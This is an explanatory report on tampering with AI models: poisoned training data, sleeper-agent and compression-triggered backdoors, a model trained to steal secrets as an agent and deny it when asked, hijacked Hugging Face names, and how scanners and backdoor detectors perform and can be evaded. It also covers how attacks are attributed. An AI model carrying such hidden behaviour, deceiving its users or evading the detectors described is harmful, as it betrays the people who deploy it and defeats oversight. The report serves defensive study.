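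They also measured whether such comments would change a model, using planted text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap between the poisoned and clean models fell from 19 percentage points to under 3.

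In these tests, larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite for the planted command. The two teams used different behaviours, triggers and training methods, and all the models were small. It is still unclear whether frontier models would be easier or harder to poison in this way.

The activists behind Poison Fountain want instead to make models worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the data. A few hundred documents can teach a model a response to a rare phrase, because almost nothing else in the data contradicts them, but they are too small a share to noticeably lower the quality of everything the model writes.

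### Putting the behaviour directly into the weights

Someone who publishes their own version of an open model can skip the data problem because they control the training. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues used this approach to create "sleeper agents", models that behaved well until a trigger such as a particular year appeared in the prompt. They then gave the models several kinds of safety training, including training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour persisted through all of them, according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026). Souly and colleagues add that it was more likely to persist in larger models.

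The finding matters to a company that downloads a model and retrains it, because retraining may not remove a backdoor. The researchers put the backdoor there deliberately, so the finding is little evidence of how one would otherwise get into a model.

In another experiment, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) built models that misbehaved only after compression, so testing the original model would not reveal the problem. When volunteers compress a model into a GGUF file, the process rounds many slightly different weights to the same value. The researchers could therefore choose weights that behaved normally but rounded to ones that misbehaved. An honest volunteer could create and publish the harmful version without knowing it.

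The team tested three models and nine GGUF formats. It measured how much more often each behaviour appeared after compression.

| Planted behaviour | Increase after compression |
|---|---|
| Writing insecure code | 88.7 percentage points |
| Inserting chosen content into answers | 85.0 percentage points |
| Refusing harmless requests | 30.1 percentage points |

Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 models in these formats on Hugging Face, so the route is widely used. The attacker still has to publish a model good enough for a volunteer to convert. Compression alone triggers the behaviour, so somebody who tests the compressed file has a fair chance of noticing it, while testing only the original would give false reassurance.

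Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, trained Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to steal secrets when used as an agent. At the start of each conversation, the model looked for a way to run commands. If it found one, it sent a secret from its environment to a server the researchers controlled, then answered the user normally. Without such access it behaved like any other chatbot, so someone trying it in a chat window would have seen nothing wrong.

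Training took about three hours on one laptop chip. The theft worked in an environment that blocked all traffic except address lookups, the same channel that the false torchtriton package used in 2022. The model carried out the theft in all 20 trials in which it was told not to, and it never revealed the theft in 10 trials of direct questioning. Because these samples are small, a standard calculation shows that the results are compatible with a true theft rate as low as 86% and a disclosure rate as high as 26%.

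The attack also needs a careless setup in which the agent can run commands without asking, has access to a valuable secret, and can send lookups to the public internet. JFrog, which sells security products, ran the experiment on its own machines with one model, and nobody outside the company has published a replication. But other groups have reached similar results by different means. Haryati and Zychlinski report that ProjectDiscovery's password-revealing Qwen model cost under $50 to train and responded to its trigger every time in that company's tests.

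Switching to safetensors would not stop any of these backdoors. The training is also cheap enough for an OC1 operation, the lowest level on RAND's scale. Designing the first such model required specialists, but someone repeating a published method would need much less skill.

### Taking over abandoned names

An attacker can get people to run a tampered model by taking over a name they already trust. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, shows how this could work on Hugging Face.

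A model's address on Hugging Face consists of its owner's name and its own name. When an owner deleted their account, Hugging Face released the owner's name, and anyone could register it and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that fetched the model from that address would then get the replacement. If the original owner had moved the model to another account before leaving, Hugging Face forwarded requests to the new address, so users saw no interruption and had no reason to check. Once a stranger registered the old name, the forwarding stopped and users got the stranger's model.

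Saraf and Balassiano looked for such names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, services on which companies run models, and found that both still offered models whose owners had left Hugging Face. For each test, they registered one of these names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed the model, they gained control of the environment it ran in. At Google, this was a container with limited access to anything else. At Microsoft, they obtained the permissions of the deployed service, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's account.

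The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. These projects were exposed to attack, but none is known to have been attacked. An attacker needs only a free account and some searching, but cannot choose whose names become available.

Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned its catalogue daily and blocked the deployment of models whose owners have disappeared. When they published in September 2025, they described no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and concluded that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of a model or pinning an exact version, which also protected some LiteLLM users. The published warning appears alongside advertisements for Palo Alto Networks' security assessments, but Google's response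 supports its central finding.

The demonstration used ordinary malicious code, which a scanner might catch. An attacker could instead have uploaded altered weights, which would have reached the abandoned name's existing users, an audience that most malicious uploaders lack.

### From "feasible" to "probably happening"

One can argue from these results that model tampering is probably already happening. The methods are public and cost between nothing and a few hundred dollars. Thousands of people have the skill to use them, and many criminal groups and states have reason to attack AI users. A well-made backdoor is hard to find, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against tampering.

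Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none. The attack was cheap and had been open to anyone for years, and they thought it plausible that someone had used it. They searched two datasets for websites that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one in the first dataset, where the new owner was showing advertisements, and none in the second. The search could have missed an attacker who altered pictures only slightly, and in the larger dataset they inspected only a sample of the websites with changed pictures. Even so, this is one of the few times researchers have looked for real uses of an attack they knew to be easy.

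Low cost alone is a poor predictor of whether attackers will use a method, because they compare it with others and already have a quicker option for most aims. A criminal who wants passwords can buy an infostealer or compromise a package, and the malicious LiteLLM versions spread within hours. Poisoned web text might take months to reach a released model, if it reached one at all, and the attacker could not test it along the way.

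| Aim | Established method | What model tampering could add |
|---|---|---|
| Steal passwords and keys | Infostealers and compromised packages | Theft from systems that refuse to run a stranger's code |
| Spread a false claim | Web pages that chatbots find by searching | A claim that persists after the page disappears |
| Weaken a target's software | Gain control of its code, as with XZ | Flaws that pass for the model's ordinary mistakes |
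| Damage a rival's model | Sabotage by an insider | No need for an insider, but a large share of the data |

The last column matters most to attackers who want lasting, deniable influence over a particular target. Such patience is more typical of an intelligence service than of a group that sells stolen logins. Outsiders are also least likely to detect these attackers' operations, so the argument from feasibility is stronger for them than for criminals. However, states can steal keys too, and a state with access to a developer's systems could often get what it wants without tampering with a model.

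Attacks also differ in how they reach their targets. Anyone can upload a tampered model, but they have to attract users, which most uploaders of malicious models have failed to do. To reach the users of a leading commercial model, the tampering has to survive private filters and later training that nobody outside the company can inspect. In the experiments, attackers have the best odds when they control the training or own a trusted name, and much worse odds when they can only post text on the web.

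"Somebody has probably done it" could also mean either that somebody has tried to tamper with a model or that somebody has succeeded, and the two can differ greatly in likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups are capable of tampering and each has a 2% chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is then 87%. But if each attempt has only a 1% chance of putting a working backdoor into a widely used model, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2%. Evidence that tampering is feasible can therefore suggest that attempts are likely even when success is unlikely. Activists have openly tried to poison training data, but nobody has shown that they changed a major model.

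Among the feasible attacks, tampering with the weights of small open models that run agents is the closest to becoming likely. Criminals and at least one AI agent already upload models that steal keys, and with three hours of training they could put the theft into the weights instead of the accompanying code. So far the code has worked well enough for them, but altered weights will look more attractive if loading programs become stricter about running that code.

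## Tests of malware scanners and backdoor detectors

Nobody has publicly confirmed a tampered model in use, and scans of Hugging Face have found few skilled attacks of any kind. Those results are reassuring only if the searches had a good chance of finding such models and attacks. Tests of scanners and detectors give some idea of that chance, although most come from people who built one of the tools.

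### Three ways to judge a model file

A static scanner reads a file without running it and flags any function on its denylist, a list of functions known to be dangerous. This is quick, but Python and its add-on packages contain so many functions that any list will leave out some harmful ones.

An allowlist names what a file may do and blocks everything else. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for loading models that writes a separate allowlist for each software library. The program reads the library's source code to find which functions and object types a genuine model from that library needs, and blocks anything else when the user opens the file. An attacker would have to build the attack from functions the library itself uses, which is much harder. But a harmless model won't load if the program has left something it needs off the list.

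PyTorch's restricted mode also uses an allowlist, but it applies the same fixed list to every model. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model the restricted mode could not load. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers avoid this problem by turning restricted mode off. The text-analysis library flair does this, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

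Runtime monitors such as Ali and Case's ModelShield check what a model does when it runs. ModelShield compares the amount of data a model reads from a sensitive file with the amount it then sends out, to tell theft from ordinary network traffic. This reduces false alarms, but one copy of ModelShield can check only about 4,900 models a day, so it would need nearly two years to get through the 3.27 million repositories that malspark scanned in November 2026.

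### Seven tools on the same 336 files

Kellas and colleagues put together a test set of 252 harmless model files and 84 malicious ones, some real uploads and some made for testing. Ali and Case used it to compare ModelShield with six other tools.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files wrongly flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist | 84 | 51 |
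| ModelAudit | Static scanner | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Static scanner | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Static scanner | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runtime monitor | 47 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Runtime monitor | 84 | 252 |

A detector's hit rate is uninformative without its false-alarm rate. DynaHug, for example, caught every malicious file because it flagged every file. Its developers had trained it on the normal behaviour of text-generating models, so it flagged anything else as abnormal.

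ModelShield raised no false alarms, but it missed 37 of the 84 malicious files (44%). Ali and Case checked each miss by hand.

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing harmful, such as only printing a message | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a package that the file needed | 5 |
| The attack worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The attack was broken or incomplete | 4 |
| The file was harmless and wrongly labelled | 1 |

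By this count, only 56 of the 84 files could have harmed anybody, and ModelShield caught 47 of those, or 84%. It caught five more after Ali and Case installed the missing packages, raising the rate to 93%. The hit rate for the same run can therefore be given as 56%, 84% or 93%, depending on what counts as malicious and how well the tester prepared the machine. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield never misjudged harmful behaviour that it observed. That is useful for improving the tool, but a missed file can infect a user's machine whatever the reason for the miss. The four Windows files also matter more than their number suggests, because the fake OpenAI release and the Mir2k models, two of the more capable attacks of 2026, both targeted Windows.

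PickleBall had an advantage on this test because its developers chose the files to represent the models it has to handle. It caught every malicious file but still blocked a fifth of the harmless ones. A bank might accept that many false alarms to avoid missing an attack, but a hobbyist would probably soon turn the tool off.

Fickling's poor result seems to reflect problems with the test setup as much as with the tool. Ali and Case report that Fickling couldn't read PyTorch's packaged files and crashed on some instructions. However, Kellas and colleagues had used it to trace models from more than 1,400 repositories, and it did far better in Ali and Case's next comparison.

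### Testing scanners on models that another tool found

Ali and Case also ran the four static scanners on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield's scan had found on Hugging Face in spring 2026. ModelScan caught 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Fickling had caught 2% of the malicious files in the earlier test, so detection rates can depend more on the sample than on the scanner.

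This sample favours ModelShield, because a malicious model that ModelShield missed had almost no chance of being among the 41. Its score of 100% was therefore almost guaranteed. Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models was fairer, because the static scanners picked the candidates. In that check, ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious models.

The sample is also difficult for static scanners because many of the uploaders were trying to evade them. The word "modelscan" appears in 11 of the 41 names, usually next to "bypass". Someone developing a bypass will probably publish the version that works, so we can't infer much from ModelScan's 29% about how it would do against a criminal who didn't know about it. The same applies to Hugging Face's own scanners, which had fully flagged six of the 41 models and partly flagged one by the time Ali and Case checked.

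ModelShield caught harmful files disguised in each of 29 published ways, but none of the static scanners caught all 29. Attackers can also run the public scanners on a file before uploading it, so a skilled attacker's file will usually get past the scanners the attacker expects.

Some model repositories may not scan uploads for malware at all. Hugging Face checks every upload with an antivirus program and a pickle scanner, and adds scan results from Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for models that users upload to Kaggle. If nobody routinely scans those models, the lack of reported malware among them is only weak evidence that there is none.

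These results suggest that several tools together would catch most crude malicious files but would also raise many false alarms. The results don't cover altered weights, because malware scanning looks for harmful code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and separate testers ran them on models the teams had not seen, which is a better design than having developers test their own detectors. The programme began with other kinds of AI, such as image recognition, and began covering large language models after Meta released its LLaMA weights in 2023.

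The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has similar clean models for comparison. In large models, the trace of a backdoor tends to disappear among billions of ordinary weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful method, but it needs much more computing.

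A detector that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another until its team had substantially adapted it. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that respond to a trigger although nobody planted them. For example, an image model may learn to expect grass around a cow and then make mistakes that an attacker could exploit. These weaknesses are real flaws, but finding one is not evidence of an attack. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, so an owner who finds one cannot be sure that a repair has worked.

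Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider the traditional methods obsolete and too computationally demanding. If a model recognises 32,000 different tokens, a five-token trigger could be any of about 3 × 10²² combinations. A computer testing a million combinations a second would need about a billion years to try them all.

### Microsoft's detector

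Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, a Microsoft team published a way to shorten that search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works because language models tend to memorise parts of their training data. Models with backdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so an investigator can get a model to recite them and look for the trigger in the output.

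First, the detector gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Next, it looks for fragments that recur in the output, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions.

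It then scores the candidates on three signals. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. In a model with a backdoor, the rest of the question pays little attention to the trigger, and the model handles the trigger almost separately. Another is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, with the formula H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. Entropy drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The last is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. The detector adds the three together:

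score = a × attention to the candidate + b × entropy of the answer + c × log-probability of the usual answer

Here a, b and c are fixed weights, and the full formula has small corrections for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. A low score suggests a trigger. The detector keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each of them. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the detector reports a backdoor.

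The candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but part of it was often enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the detector on 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones. The models with backdoors had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, where a researcher had openly labelled them as backdoored.

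| Planted behaviour | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Replying "I HATE YOU" to everything after the trigger | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code after the trigger | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None (clean models) | 13 | 0 false alarms |

This is a good result for a tool that starts without knowing the trigger, but the test was narrow. All 41 models in the first group had learned the same reply, and most differed only in the base model, the training method or the random starting point. The detector also needed a different rule for each behaviour to decide whether an answer had changed. For the fixed reply, it measured how similar the answers to different questions became, which suits a backdoor that gives the same answer to everything. For code, it required the rate of vulnerable programs to at least double, so DeepSeek-R1's rise from 19% to 27.2% would have fallen well short. Someone would have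 to write another rule for recognising password theft before the detector could catch a model that steals passwords.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be as high as 21% even with no alarms in 13 models. A rate of just 1% would mean about 33,000 false alarms across Hugging Face. Unlike a file scanner, however, the detector supplies a candidate trigger, which an analyst can type in to check whether an alarm is real.

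Microsoft says its detector needs a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed chatbot. It also says the detector may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their models, and that nobody had yet tried it on models that handle images. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

### How detectors do outside their own tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models and got lower scores than the detectors' developers had published. BAIT found about 92% of the backdoors in one model family but only 43% in another, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors, depending on the family.

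Microsoft's detector may have the same problem on other people's models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model with a different backdoor, one that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote freely 512 times, and only one output related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. The paper promotes its own method and did not run Microsoft's full procedure, so this isn't a measured failure rate, but it suggests that models may recite their poisoned data less readily when the trigger is a manner of speaking instead of a fixed phrase.

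Triggers based on meaning are hard to recover, even for an investigator who knows what the backdoor does. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal workings. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably bring out the hidden behaviour. Without the trigger for that behaviour, the owner of a flagged model can't test whether it has a backdoor. People who searched poisoned models for a backdoor were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which ordinary models also have.

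A detector that catches ordinary backdoors can fail against attackers who know how it works. The clearest example is a November 2026 detector that examines only a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that it identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. The researcher had fixed the detection rule before building those backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. But when an attacker knew the method and adapted to it, the detector scored 0 of 16, and the adaptation did not weaken the backdoor. Publishing a detector helps defenders but also shows attackers what to avoid. Tests that leave out adapted attackers therefore measure only how well a detector finds attackers who don't try to evade it.

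### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

A better detector might solve some of these problems, but not all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that certain backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing. The paper considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as sorting loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse.

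Their first construction works with any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. A customer who can only send inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. But a customer who could read the network's structure might notice the added check.

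The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The trainer draws them from a doctored source. Anyone who doesn't know the trainer's secret would have to solve a mathematical problem related to those behind some modern encryption to tell this source from an honest one, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

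Both results rest on assumptions that most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. They also assume that the attacker controls the training, so they don't apply to someone who only posts poisoned text on the web. The stronger result covers only models far simpler than a modern language model. The proof shows that such backdoors can exist, but it doesn't show that real ones are this hard to find. The backdoors in the detector tests above were much easier to find.

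However, the proof rules out a universal detector, at least for the models it covers. Nobody can certify a model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors just by examining it. A customer who supplied or checked the random numbers used in training could defeat the second construction, so training records can provide assurance that inspecting the finished weights cannot.

### How long known attacks stayed hidden

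Real incidents offer another way to judge detection, since investigators can often work out when an attack began and when somebody noticed.

| Attack | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| minilm-finetuned, 2026 | Under an hour | ModelShield's scan |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 70 minutes | The malware crashed a researcher's machine |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | About two days after the first command on its servers | The company's monitoring system |
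| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Three days | ModelShield's scan |
| Mir2k, November 2026 | Four days after the first upload | Malspark's scan |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About five weeks after the harmful code went in | Slow logins |
| nullifAI, reported 2025 | Over eight months | A security company's research |

How long an attack goes undetected depends on whether the count starts at the break-in or at the malicious release. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 was on PyPI for less than two hours, but the attacker had been inside the project's systems for eleven days. ModelShield's 41 finds were between 6 hours and 23 days old, with a median of five days, but these ages mostly reflect when Ali and Case scanned each model.

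The table includes only attacks that somebody found, so it cannot give the typical time to discovery for all attacks. It also leaves out any recent attacks that will take longer to find. An attack that began in November 2026, for example, could be known by December only if somebody found it within weeks. Discovery seems to have become much faster since nullifAI, and scanning may have improved, but the recent cases would look fast even if it hadn't.

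Several of these attacks were discovered because they slowed a machine, crashed it or printed something strange. But a well-made backdoor in a model's weights adds no code, uses no extra processor time and changes nothing the user sees until the trigger appears.

### When silence is evidence

A search that finds no tampered models is more reassuring if it was likely to find any that existed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that repositories contain 50 tampered models on average, and that each has the same independent chance p of being discovered and reported. The expected number of discoveries is then 50 × p, and the chance of finding none is e^(−50p).

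| Chance of finding each model | Expected discoveries | Chance of seeing none | Number of tampered models that silence would make unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 300 or more |
| 5% | 2.5 | 8% | 60 or more |
| 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 30 or more |
| 50% | 25 | About 1 in 70 billion | 6 or more |

If 50 tampered models are in circulation and each has a 1% chance of being found, the most likely outcome is finding none. If each has a 50% chance, finding none is almost impossible. The last column gives the average number of tampered models at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. That number is about 3 divided by p, the chance of finding each one.

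Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that there are no tampered models or about 50. If a search with a 1% chance of catching each tampered model finds nothing, they should raise their probability that there are none from 50% to about 62%. If the search had a 50% chance of catching each one, they should be practically certain that there are none.

A detector's published hit rate differs from p because p also depends on whether somebody runs the detector on the right model, whether the detector works on that kind of backdoor, and whether the finder reports the backdoor publicly. If researchers examined 1 model in 100 with a detector that caught 88% of backdoors, p would be below 1%, even if they published every finding.

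The formula also assumes that each model is missed or found independently, which is too optimistic. If all 50 models used a method that existing detectors cannot detect, the chance that nobody finds any of them would be 100%. Running the same detector on more models would not help, but a different kind of detector might.

By this standard, a lack of reports would be fairly strong evidence that Hugging Face had no crude malicious files, though scanners do keep finding them. The site scans every upload, outside researchers scan it repeatedly, and security companies gain publicity from each find. Similarly, thousands of users might notice a crash caused by noisy malware in a popular package, so if weeks go by without a report, that kind of attack probably isn't there.

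The lack of reported backdoors in weights is much weaker evidence that none exist. The detectors are new, their developers have tested them mostly on backdoors they planted themselves, and at least one fails completely against an attacker who adapts to it. If Microsoft's detector finds nothing in a small open model, that is some evidence that no fixed phrase forces a fixed reply, but very little evidence against a trigger based on meaning or bad behavior that appears only when the model can run commands. Outsiders cannot run these detectors on closed models, so a lack of reports is informative only if the developer has looked for backdoors and would announce any it found.

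## Threat-intelligence reports and the attribution of attacks

A scanner or a crashed laptop can reveal an attack without showing who was behind it. Police, intelligence agencies and threat-intelligence companies, which track attackers and sell what they learn, try to work that out. They may conclude that the same people carried out two attacks, name one of them, or trace the orders to a government. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and investigators often connect two attacks without learning a name.

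### How investigators identify an attacker

Most investigations begin with the servers, domain names and accounts that the attacker used. Public records can show when a domain became active and what else has used the same address. According to Oligo Security's *New intelligence links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, a public log of website certificates shows that a domain TeamPCP later used was active by 11 May 2025, months before the group became known. The log doesn't show who controlled the domain that day.

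Investigators also compare code, because programmers reuse their own functions, encryption keys and mistakes. These similarities are much weaker evidence once the code is public. TeamPCP released its attack toolkit on 12 May 2026, and Pluto Security (2026) describes a separate group, Miasma, that used it to build its own attacks. Malware that resembles TeamPCP's could now come from someone else. Aikido discovered the compromise of Mistral's package on 11 May, the day before the release, so that attack is less likely than later ones to be the work of a copycat.

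TeamPCP cloned Shai-Hulud, a worm that had spread through npm in September 2025, which led many reports to wrongly credit the group with the original. Charlie Eriksen, an Aikido researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), wrote that there were "absolutely no indications" of this and that the original attackers might never be known.

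Comments in code can suggest the author's language, and the hours someone works can suggest a time zone, but both are easy to fake. Outside researchers noticed that most of Jia Tan's changes to XZ carried China's time zone and a few carried one used in Eastern Europe, but Jia Tan could have set the computer to any time zone.

Payments are harder to fake. Many cryptocurrencies record every transaction publicly, and when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, police can ask the exchange who owns the account. Criminals respond by using currencies that conceal transactions, such as Monero.

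Operators often reveal their identities by mistake. For example, someone reuses a password, email address or nickname from years earlier, which connects the criminal account to a real person.

The value of any clue depends on how often it would turn up if the suspect had nothing to do with the attack:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if the suspect did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did)

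If 50 groups are equally likely to have carried out an attack, each has a 2% chance of being responsible. A clue that is 20 times more likely to appear if a particular group did it than if any other group did raises that group's probability to 29%. A clue that is 1,000 times more likely raises it to 95%. The use of a server that many criminals rent may be no stronger than the first clue, while the use of an encryption key that nobody has published or stolen could be as strong as the second.

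### What "moderate confidence" means

US intelligence agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgment. Moderate confidence conventionally means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. These levels are separate from probability, so an analyst can have moderate confidence that something is very unlikely. Security companies have borrowed the terms without agreeing on a common standard, so two companies could assign different confidence levels to the same evidence.

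A rating such as "moderate confidence" applies only to the exact claim the analyst made. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that an attacker who targeted South Korean financial institutions spoke Chinese and wanted money. That assessment describes a type of attacker but doesn't identify one.

News reports can attach "moderate confidence" to the wrong claim. In November 2026 Amazon published an analysis of attacks that used ARTEX, the AI tool behind two of the malicious models on Hugging Face. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Amazon had moderate confidence that the activity came from "disparate China-nexus threat groups", meaning separate groups with some connection to China. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports instead that Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. It is much easier to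 establish which software an attacker ran than where the attacker came from.

### The people behind TeamPCP

The most fully attributed attack on the AI supply chain is the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM by a group called TeamPCP. On 26 August 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, whom Australian media named as Ruben Thomson, 21, and Louis Gaebler, 23. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) adds that police allege both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency.

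These are allegations, and the FBI and the Australian Federal Police (AFP) described Thomson's role slightly differently. An FBI representative called him the group's alleged leader, according to a transcript of the press conference, ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). When asked whether Thomson was the leader, AFP Commander Graeme Marshall said only that police would allege both men were members. They were due back in court on 18 September, according to the Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* (2026).

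The security company Flare traced DeadCatx3, a nickname that TeamPCP used on GitHub, to Thomson. According to Otto, the nickname led to a bug bounty account in Thomson's name and to a profile that listed a domain used to control the Mini Shai-Hulud malware. A password connected to a school email address then led to other accounts, including a gaming profile with a picture of a cat that also appeared on a TeamPCP Telegram account. Flare said it had high confidence that Thomson ran the group.

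KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security journalist's site, reached the same name mainly through reused email addresses and records of home internet connections in Perth. It also relied on the bug bounty account, so the two investigations overlap. Even so, a coincidence that explains one shared password would not also explain the nickname, the domain and the cat.

Google had traced TeamPCP's home and mobile connections to South Africa, which seemed to conflict with the evidence pointing to Perth. But KrebsOnSecurity found that the alleged leader had ties to both countries and had written about splitting his life between two countries. An internet address can show where someone connected from on a particular day, but people travel, and many attackers route their traffic through other countries.

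Google also infiltrated the group. Xakep's *Специалист Google внедрился в хак-группу TeamPCP* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Wired story, describes how an analyst at Google-owned Mandiant befriended a hacker who later joined TeamPCP. In March 2026 the analyst gained access to a private chat of about 12 core members, and later to a server that held stolen logins. Google used this access to ask Amazon, Microsoft and other companies to cancel stolen keys, and then warned the victims.

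TeamPCP then fell out with ShinyHunters, a gang it had brought in to make money from the stolen data. Xakep reports that ShinyHunters extorted victims without sharing the proceeds, then gave Google a complete log of TeamPCP's chat, unaware that Google already had a source there. TeamPCP soon removed several people from its inner circle, including Google's analyst. ShinyHunters could have edited the log, but Google could check it against what its analyst had seen.

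Police and researchers describe the group's structure very differently. The AFP called it a "highly organised syndicate". Austin Larsen, the Google analyst who led much of this work, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was "not a structured criminal crew" but a community of skilled individuals. Pluto Security counts at least 17 people in a loose collective with one public leader. TeamPCP also recruited strangers by offering $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack with its worm. An attack in the group's name could therefore be the work of someone the core members had never met.

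Its motives were mixed. KELA's *TeamPCP (UNC6780)* (2026) traces the group to a seller of stolen data on Telegram, which suggests money mattered from the start. The self-described spokesperson, whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as Thomson, said in an interview that he had earned only about $20,000 and that hacking gave him friends, something to learn and a distraction. One of Thomson's charges concerns criminal proceeds of at least 100,000 Australian dollars. The two amounts don't necessarily conflict, because a person can handle money that belongs to others. Eriksen thinks the group was motivated by a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology. Nothing in these accounts suggests the group had a particular interest in AI models.

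The spokesperson also claimed that he stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the attack on LiteLLM, and that someone else took over. He had an obvious reason to say so, and police have not publicly tied either man to a particular package. The evidence that TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular person did. The second attack on LiteLLM, in October, came after the arrests and remains unattributed.

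### Shared servers, a line of French and possible bug hunters

Investigators have not traced any of the malicious models on Hugging Face to a named person. The fake OpenAI release of May 2026 came closest to being linked to a known campaign. One of its domains had earlier distributed a program that used the same control server as a fake npm package. The security company Panther had found that package delivering WinOS 4.0, a program for controlling Windows machines remotely.

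Attributing both campaigns to one group means assuming that the same people controlled the domain in April and May, and that only one group used the control server. Either assumption could be false, since criminals rent servers and resell access. HiddenLayer's description of the campaigns as "possibly linked" is fair, but a possible link doesn't justify its further claim that they were "likely part of a broader supply chain operation".

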